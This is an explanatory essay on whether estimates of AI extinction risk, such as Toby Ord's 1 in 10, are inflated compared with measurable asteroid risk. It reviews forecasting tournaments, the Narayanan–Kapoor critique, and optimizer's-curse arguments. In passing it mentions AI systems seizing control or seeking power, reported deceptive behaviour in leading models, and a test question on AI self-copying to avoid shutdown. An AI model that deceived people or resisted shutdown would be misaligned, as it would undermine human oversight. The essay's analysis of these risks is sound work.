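# Critics who say AI extinction estimates are inflated beside measurable asteroid risk

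## What the asteroid and AI estimates measure

Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival often estimate and compare the probability of each. The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned artificial intelligence (roughly, AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human values) and about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets. The first number is 100,000 times the second. Critics reply that the two are not comparable, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, while there are no past AI catastrophes on record to count. Some critics add that the AI estimates are too high.

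### Ord's table

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. An AI system that seized control might keep people alive because they interested it, but Ord would still count that as an existential catastrophe, since humans would no longer decide their own future. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI is therefore an upper limit on his estimate for extinction, which he doesn't give separately.

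Public discussion tends to mix estimates of different events. Axios' round-up *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction beside a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. An asteroid figure could fairly be compared with only one of these estimates, because they describe different events.

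Ord's estimates cover the period up to 2120, according to Aird's (2020) database of such estimates. Ord counts a catastrophe as happening at the point of no return, which may come well before anyone dies. He also allows for people's efforts to protect themselves. His total for all risks is 1 in 6, but he thinks it would be nearer 1 in 3 if the world mostly kept ignoring them.

Ord offered the figures in his table as rough estimates, not measurements. "Don't take these numbers to be completely objective," he wrote, in a passage that Aird quotes. He asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude and said each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if both errors narrowed the gap, making the AI risk 1 in 30 and the asteroid risk 3 in 1,000,000, the AI risk would still be about 11,000 times larger.

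Ord also called AI the most speculative case for a major risk in *The Precipice*. When the host of Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) quoted that line to him, Ord answered that it was "certainly less speculative now", though he added that some bright people in AI still think the danger overblown. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he noted that his risk estimates, including the one for AI, were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. He thought some developments in AI since the book suggested a higher risk and others a lower one.

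### How astronomers build an asteroid estimate

The calculation begins with small rocks, because small rocks hit often. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, who use asteroids as their example of a risk that people can estimate properly, outline the logic: observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, impact frequency falls with size in a regular way, and so one can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has ever seen. Telescope catalogues of objects near the Earth's orbit supply a second count. The usual form of the relationship is a power law,

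N(≥D) = k · D^(−b),

where N is the number of impacts per year by bodies at least D across, k sets the overall rate, and b says how quickly the large bodies thin out. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which one can extend.

Published figures give a feel for the slope. The economist Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, puts the yearly chance of an impact causing local mass casualties at 1 in 20,000, and of one that NASA would describe as risking the "possible collapse of civilization" at 1 in 700,000. That second class starts at about one kilometre. For asteroids of ten kilometres or more, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, the philosopher William MacAskill gives 1 in 200 million a year as the estimate before astronomers had searched for them systematically. Ten times the diameter thus means roughly 290 times fewer impacts, which makes b about 2.5.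 (Real fits bend in places, so this is only a rough sketch.)

The next step is to estimate the size at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. The main danger is dust, which darkens and cools the planet until harvests fail. Researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physical assumptions to calculate how much energy it takes to lift enough dust. Under the convention Ord reports, objects larger than ten kilometres count as extinction threats, while those between one and ten kilometres could cause a severe global catastrophe, and perhaps an existential one near the top of that range.

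The last step removes the known objects from the estimate. A long-run average treats every asteroid as a random draw, but once astronomers have plotted an asteroid's orbit, they can calculate where it will be for the next century. If it will miss Earth, it adds nothing to the risk over that period. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than one kilometre within a decade, a project called Spaceguard. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that by 2020 astronomers knew of four near-Earth asteroids above ten kilometres and believed they had found them all. They put the number between one and ten kilometres at about 920 and had found some 95% of those, leaving around 46 undiscovered. They infer the total from the pace of discovery. As fewer of the asteroids they spot are new, fewer can be left. MacAskill, in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, puts the share found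 at 93% for asteroids above one kilometre and more than 98% for those above ten.

The Spaceguard survey greatly changed the estimated risk. MacAskill puts the yearly chance that an extinction-level asteroid hits Earth at less than 1 in 15 billion after the survey. For probabilities this small, the chance over a century is about a hundred times the yearly chance.

| Event | Per year | Per century |
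|---|---|---|
| Hit by an asteroid of about 1 km or more, long-run average | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Hit by an asteroid of 10 km or more, before Spaceguard | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Hit by an asteroid of 10 km or more, after Spaceguard | under 1 in 15 billion | under 1 in 150 million |
| Existential catastrophe from asteroids or comets (Ord) | – | 1 in 1 million |
| Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (Ord) | – | 1 in 10 |

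MacAskill says the estimated risk fell a hundredfold. His two rounded figures give a factor of 75, but Ord starts from 1 in 1.5 million for an average century, and dividing that by a hundred gives the same final estimate. The estimate fell because astronomers learned more about where the asteroids were heading, not because any asteroid changed course. Such estimates can also rise for a while. Chevalier recounts that the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, would hit the Earth peaked at 3% in February 2025, before further tracking ruled out the threat.

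### Where judgement enters the asteroid figure

Even the asteroid estimate in the table is some way from a raw measurement. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is about 150 times higher than the post-survey chance of a hit by a ten-kilometre asteroid. It is also about 300 times higher than a 2022 estimate by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist's article criticising Ord's numbers, reports that Salotti gave odds of roughly 1 in 300 million that an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity would strike within a hundred years.

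Comets probably explain much of the difference. NASA usually says they hit about a hundred times less often than asteroids, but Ord points out that a greater share of comets are large, so at ten kilometres the two rates are similar. That would put the risk from comets alone at something like 1 in 1.5 million per century, and no survey has reduced it, because comets spend most of their time too far away to see. The philosopher Joel Marks writes in *The Worst Case* (2022) that astronomers could not detect a comet of this size until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It might then reach the Earth in under a year, and an interception mission built from scratch would take far longer.

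Whether anyone could deflect such an object is in dispute. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the methods under discussion applied to bodies of existential size, since a rock ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. Marks cites a more hopeful calculation, by Lubin and Cohen, that present technology could deal with a ten-kilometre impactor even at short notice, provided that governments had prepared in advance; the only mature means is nuclear. Nor does anyone know whether the impact would finish the job. People might survive on stockpiled food. One can write the whole estimate as a product:

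P(catastrophe) = P(object on course to hit) × P(nobody stops it) × P(the impact destroys humanity's potential).

Astronomers have measured the first factor fairly well for asteroids and less well for comets. The other two are judgements, but no probability exceeds 1, so the product cannot be larger than the first factor, whatever one thinks about deflection and food stores. The long-run rate of impacts by asteroids above one kilometre is 1 in 7,000 per century, and astronomers have ruled out impacts from about 95% of these objects, which leaves a risk of roughly 1 in 140,000. Even if every such impact would cause an existential catastrophe and nobody would stop any of them, Ord's AI figure would still be 14,000 times the asteroid risk.

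Human history provides a second upper limit on natural extinction risk, covering comets and undiscovered natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each, the chance of surviving this long would be about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the total natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning is nearly useless for technological risk, because industrial civilisation is only about two centuries old. Ord says a record that short would be compatible with a risk of 50% per century.

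### Where the 1 in 10 comes from

For AI, Ord starts from an initial impression of the size of the risk and adjusts it based on arguments and expert opinion. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he sees about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that humanity survives and stays in charge of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20% by the 50% gives his estimate of about 10%.

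Ord supports the first input, the 50%, with his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and with surveys in which AI experts and the public both gave estimates at about the same level. For the second, the 20%, he argues that humans control the planet because of their cognitive abilities, and that a more capable entity would take that advantage away. He also cites the people trying to align such systems with human values, who find the work extremely hard and are not very hopeful. Most of the disagreement must be about this second number, because raising the first to 100% would only double the total. In the interview, Ord suggests that a reasonable value for the second could be anywhere between 5% and 95%. With the first held at 50%, that gives a total between 2.5% and 47.5%.

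The result is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, whether or not a frequency or a model supports that belief. The article on Ord's 1 in 6 contrasts this with probability as frequency, using the example of a weather forecaster. Forecasts of a 1 in 6 chance of rain are well calibrated if it rains on one in six of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of existential catastrophe this way. The article suggests that such numbers are best read as a ranking of threats by likelihood. Ord goes further and uses the size of his estimates to argue for action.

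Ord told his interviewers that a critic who put the AI risk at 2% would not be far from him, because in an area so dependent on judgement, a little evidence can shift someone's estimate by a factor of five. But he rejects the demand that the estimate begin near zero and stay there until someone proves otherwise. He says that rule may help science keep out false positives, but a person trying to believe what is likely should be realistic rather than sceptical. Much of the dispute is about where the estimate should start. Ord's arguments will seem too weak to justify 10% to someone who thinks an unprecedented event should start with a very low probability, but more than strong enough to someone who starts at even odds.

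Other estimates in Aird's database show the same contrast between the two risks. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that a major asteroid would cause an "infinite impact", meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, at 0.00013% over a hundred years, or about 1 in 770,000, which is close to Ord's figure. For AI they gave 0–10%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the share of the future's expected value lost to failed alignment at 10%, a figure he called "kind of a random number". Aird also warns that many of the estimators had seen each other's figures, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

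### Three separate claims

Critics of the AI figure may mean that it is ungrounded, that it is inflated, or that the AI risk is smaller than the asteroid risk. None of these claims implies the next, because an ungrounded figure could be too low or right by luck, and an inflated one could be reduced substantially and still be much larger than the asteroid figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI estimates are ungrounded and suspect that they are also inflated. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the arguments behind high estimates to make the case that they are inflated. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the pseudonymous blogger titotal give a more general reason to expect overestimates of whichever risks are most uncertain.

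James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of *The Precipice* in 2020, supports the first two claims but not the third. In Aird's summary, Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century, or 1 in 2,000. He asked readers not to take the number very seriously, because he did not think anyone had enough information for a sensible estimate. The number is 1/200 of Ord's estimate for AI and 500 times his estimate for asteroids. It also covers only one route to catastrophe, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought some of its inputs were too low.

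The claim that AI is the smaller risk needs much more support. If Ord's asteroid figure is about right, the claim is true only if his AI figure is more than 100,000 times too high. Someone who accepts his 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity must put the chance of then losing control of the future below 1 in 500,000. That is a confident probability about AI, and anyone who thinks such probabilities have no basis has little reason to assert it. Some experts give very low numbers. Chevalier observes that the 1 in 700,000 yearly chance of a civilisation-threatening asteroid falls within the range that individuals have offered for extinction by AI. Those low numbers are also subjective probabilities and need the same kind of support as Ord's.

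## Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI extinction odds have no sound basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade someone who doubts a forecast. The first is induction, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it happened in similar past cases, called the reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The second is deduction from a reliable model of how something works. The third, for a forecaster who has neither, is to offer a subjective probability and ask for trust.

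Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI, and no model good enough, to provide a basis for estimating its odds. They accept that asteroid risk can be calculated because an impact involves a purely physical system, whereas the danger from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it. Estimates of AI extinction therefore rest on judgement, which they regard as a guess when no record or model supports it.

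Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to academic forecasts of AI extinction, they accept that companies may find such forecasts useful, and they largely agree that one can give probabilities to unique events. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning open releases of AI models, owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject. They also think officials misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. Axios similarly notes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

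### Whether AI has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no event has a single correct reference class. They reject the reference classes they have seen proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They say none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

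In 2023 the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff tried to base estimates of AI risk on reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. One class consists of alleged extinction threats for which some estimate exists, including asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and biological weapons. Their average estimated chance of killing everyone within fifty years is about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000. Someone who knew only that AI belonged on this list might start with that figure, which is roughly a thousandth of the fifty-year risk implied by Ord's estimate of 10% per century.

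His other classes give much higher averages, 3.9% for threatening inventions and 6.7% for species that meet a newly dominant one, so the choice of class can change the answer more than a thousandfold. The answer also depends on which species are averaged within a class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven great ape species, so the average across all eight is 6%. Across all 450 primate species, it is 0.1%.

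The estimate for inventions depends on his starting assumption, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. After n threatening inventions with no extinction, his method gives

chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5 / (n + 1).

Ten such inventions give 4.5% and a hundred give 0.5%, and somebody has to decide which inventions count as threatening.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic. His overall range for extinction by AI before 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He still finds the exercise useful because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. It also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say there is no reference class, since there are several, though a sceptic would not have to accept any of them. The low end of his range is still a hundred times Ord's asteroid figure, over a shorter period.

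Attempts at deduction have a similar weakness. Rose Hadshar sets out one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities: 65% that AI systems able to plan and act strategically become feasible by 2070, 80% that people have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and 65% that some deployed systems then seek power in ways that do very great damage. The product is about 14%. The weakness is in the inputs, which are all judgements, and no measured factor caps the product as one does for asteroids. Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, derived rough probabilities of doom from a classification of the ways humanity might survive AI. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but someone must still estimate the probability of each way of surviving.

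### What the forecasting tournament found

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence about subjective estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

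For the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the estimates were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives to persuade others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would not soon be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written explanations and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster.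 One team, for example, speculated that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the wide spread of AI extinction estimates as a sign that the estimates have no basis. But estimates of natural extinction risk in the same tournament also varied widely. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, the 95th percentile for AI extinction was about 489,000 times the 5th. For natural extinction, excluding diseases, the ratio was about 66,500. Natural risks include asteroids, for which astronomers have counts and orbits. A wide spread may show only that people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities, or haven't looked up the science.

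The tournament also allows a comparison of the two kinds of risk by a single method. The superforecasters' median for natural extinction by 2100 was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, and their median for AI was 88 times as high. The natural figure includes supervolcanoes and exploding stars as well as asteroids and comets, so the ratio for asteroids alone would presumably be larger. Even this sceptical group's forecasts don't support the claim that AI is the smaller risk, although Narayanan and Kapoor would give the AI figure little weight.

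Such numbers can also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of college graduates for percentages, their median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell 600,000-fold to 1 in 30 million, well below Ord's asteroid figure. Some of the drop may come from the examples rather than the format. In the discussion under the announcement, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect on experts and superforecasters would be smaller, but the institute had not tested them. Even a hundredfold drop would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.03%.

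The first check of the tournament's forecasts against events came in September 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who must choose should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. These results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters on AI, but they support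 the broader point that a short-range record can't yet settle whose long-range estimate is better.

### Whether anyone could catch a forecaster who exaggerates

Narayanan and Kapoor further object to relying on track records because AI extinction is a tail risk, a very unlikely event with very large consequences. They argue that a forecaster could overestimate such risks for a lifetime without anyone noticing.

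Researchers grade forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that compares probability forecasts with what happened. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two follow different rules on only one question in a hundred, and even there they differ by less than a percentage point. Writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is about

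ε²/4 = 0.000025 for the logarithmic score, and ε³/3 = 0.0000003 for the Brier score.

Luck affects scores far more than F's advantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the number of questions needed to detect the advantage is roughly 0.1 divided by its square, which is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

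These numbers assume that F and G answer different questions, so either might happen to get an easier set. In a tournament, people usually answer the same ones. If F and G both say 70%, they get the same score whatever happens, and the luck cancels out. Only questions with a true probability below 1% add any noise to the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but it needs only a small change to their calculation. The variance of the difference between the two scores is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the number of questions must be about

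N = 2.7 × variance / advantage²,

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. This gives 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score.

| Questions needed to catch G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
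| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

No forecaster answers 100,000 questions, but F and G agree on 99% of them, so those questions can't be used to tell the two apart. A test limited to rare events would need only about a thousand questions. Among 1,100 such questions, G's forecasts would imply about 11 events, but only five or six would happen. Such a test would be large but possible, so "undetectable" is too strong.

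Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions about rare events, and the test gets harder as that minimum falls. A forecaster who did well on those questions might still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. That record wouldn't persuade anyone to believe the announcement. This objection doesn't depend on how many questions the test needs, and it is the better reason to doubt that track records can settle the matter.

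### Reasons to expect estimates that are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are inflated, first because of who makes them. They say people often go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They also see a large overlap between forecasters and the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI.

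The tournament gives this some support. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and the experts gave higher estimates of AI risk. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. But some people may have joined the movement because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether the higher estimates come from bias or knowledge.

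Hadshar reports another pattern that fits their suspicion. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI extinction. The median was 0.24% among the top fifth of experts and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. But she adds that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, which may be why they predict each other so well. Even 0.088% is about 20 times the superforecasters' median for natural extinction.

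Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is how the logarithmic score penalizes mistakes. A forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who says 1% when the truth is 1 in a million loses very little. They argue that someone with a wide range of estimates in mind will therefore report a number near the top of it. It isn't clear that this is a bias. If someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the logarithmic score rewards an answer of about 5%, the average, which is also the right probability for that person to use in a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". In any case, the tournament scored its long-range questions differently.

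In another footnote they grant that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, and they set them aside because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so need to defend them. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but it doesn't establish whether forecasters overestimate the risk on balance. The superforecasters' record on AI progress points to at least one error in the other direction.

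### Whether governments can do without the numbers

Supporters of forecasting reply that officials rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" is itself a vague probability. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree and how opinion changes with events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still predicting that it would not. The invasion began on February 24. Extinction forecasts can't be checked against events so quickly, so this example supports forecasting in general better than it supports the extinction estimates.

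Financial markets are a closer parallel. Investors estimate a particular company's chance of bankruptcy from the details of its situation, even though the event can't be repeated to establish a frequency. Their estimates affect the share price, which banks and pension funds act on, so society already has ways to make subjective probabilities usable. But thousands of other companies have failed before, and traders lose money when they misjudge a bankruptcy, whereas nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would end.

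The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the unreliability of risk estimates also undermines their own claims. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Their advice to choose policies that work across a range of estimates is easier to defend, but someone has to say how wide the range is, and the policies should also work if the risk is high. The exact number may matter less for some decisions than either side supposes. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although their median estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of eight.

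### Whether new evidence can change the estimates

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that AI risk probabilities lack a meaningful foundation and added a comparison with asteroids. The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth reflected only gaps in measurement, which further tracking could close, whereas the chance of nuclear war depends on events that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They want governments to fund such research and to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when it occurs, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands.

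This is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, where they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about AI extinction. But according to a summary of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they still found it "strange" that readers would revise their view of AI's future because OpenAI had released GPT-5. They plan to publish a book on their approach in 2027.

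Much new evidence has appeared since 2024. Axios described large advances over the year to September 2026 in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a 2026 statement in which leading scientists at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned that the automation of AI research may be close and that systems could advance beyond human control. Researchers have also seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge but regard as an engineering problem. Some people have revised their estimates, including one blogger whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, as *My P(doom) is 17.42%* recounts.

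After the tournament, its organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Proof that such AI was coming would therefore raise the sceptical superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be below the experts' original 2%.

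In a follow-up in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse without recovery) was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so progress in AI's abilities mostly confirms what both already expected.

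The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. One of the best test questions the groups found was whether an organisation that tests AI models, such as METR, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is therefore too strong, since sceptics have named evidence that would change their minds. But the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Much of the rest comes from different starting points. The sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group starts from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

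## Why the most uncertain risks may be overestimated

People who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) sees this pattern in Ord's table, where unaligned AI ranks far above nuclear war and climate change. Garfinkel suggests that differences in how hard the risks are to analyse may explain much of the ranking.

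Suppose someone hears about a plausible new threat and gives it a 10% chance of being a major risk to humanity's survival. If they could then study it until the matter was clear, Garfinkel thinks there is about a 90% chance that they would end up less worried. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, many serious people feared that overpopulation would soon bring catastrophe. A newcomer might reasonably have given that idea 10%, although hindsight shows it was not a major risk. (Garfinkel reserves 10% for the most plausible threats. He would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations.)

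Some threats are easier to estimate clearly than others. Climate researchers have partly validated models, evidence of how past temperature changes affected living things, and precise concepts such as sea level. People who study misaligned AI have abstract arguments that use ambiguous words like "intelligence", rough analogies, and observations of present systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Even if the danger is very small, it is hard to see how they could become confident of that, so their estimates stay high. Asteroids are at the other extreme, since tracking the large ones sharply lowered the estimated risk of an impact.

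Garfinkel doesn't conclude that people are wrong to worry more about AI. He compares the situation to a choice between two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of paying every time and a 90% chance of never paying. A player can look up the first machine's model number but can learn nothing about the second. Usually the player finds that the first never pays, and should then play the second, even though it probably never pays either.

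### When a shrinking worry is a sign of error

People who can predict that study will probably make them less worried don't necessarily need to lower their estimates now, as Gregory Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Consistency requires only that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a forecast that a head of state will die before a given date should fall slightly on most days and jump on a few.

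Suppose that a 10% estimate has a 90% chance of falling to 0.1% on further study. Writing x for its value in the remaining cases,

0.10 = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × x, so x = 0.991.

The person must therefore think there is a 10% chance that study would make them about 99% sure of catastrophe. Someone who finds that absurd should start with a lower estimate. A commenter on Garfinkel's post thought that about 99% of such first impressions would fall to 1% or less. If so, the starting estimate could be no higher than about 2%, even if the remaining 1% of impressions rose to certainty.

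So the fact that most worries shrink does not prove that they were inflated, though a long run of worries that all shrank would count against the 10%. If 10% were right for each of 30 unrelated threats, the chance that study would reduce every one would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. For six threats, it would be 53%. Garfinkel's list of threats that seem serious at first sight has only six entries, including AI and nuclear war, and study has not dispelled all of them.

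### The optimizer's curse

The blogger titotal makes a different argument, treating each estimate as a measurement that may contain a large error. The highest of many such measurements is likely to rank first partly because its error was upward. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their simplest example, which the entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are each worth zero. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will average 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

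The effect is well established in statistics. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, warns that the largest few of many estimates will probably be substantially too high. The mistake is to take the winning option's estimate at face value. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice itself wasn't necessarily bad.

When a risk tops a list of very uncertain estimates, its position is itself evidence that the estimate is too high, as titotal (2026) points out in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. Lowering the estimate is therefore a response to new evidence, even if it can look like a change of mind without any. Companies already reason this way at auctions, bidding less than they think an item is worth because winning would mean that nobody else valued it so highly.

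### How titotal's model works

titotal simulates a researcher who ranks 100 possible threats to humanity. The simulation first gives each threat a true probability, drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2 and a floor of 10^(−7), or 1 in 10 million. Under this rule, a threat ten times as dangerous is ten times as rare. The simulation then multiplies each true probability by a random error factor, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% becomes exactly 100%.

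The researcher sees only the estimates and picks the highest. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold.

titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths, asteroid impacts and many other dangers roughly follow one, and took the size of the errors from the spread of answers in expert surveys. Since nobody can check either choice against actual extinctions, the post varies them:

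| Change to the model | Approximate median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | 60,000-fold |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | 1,000-fold |
| 1,000 threats | 1 million-fold |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | 10-fold |
| Exponent 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | over 100-fold |

Each additional order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors raises the overestimate about a hundredfold. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 makes little difference, because errors already determine the ranking. With every setting at its most extreme, the overestimate reaches a factor of a trillion. With a low exponent, few threats, small errors and a strong bias against predicting doom, the top threat can be underestimated. titotal says the true figure could be orders of magnitude above or below the headline result.

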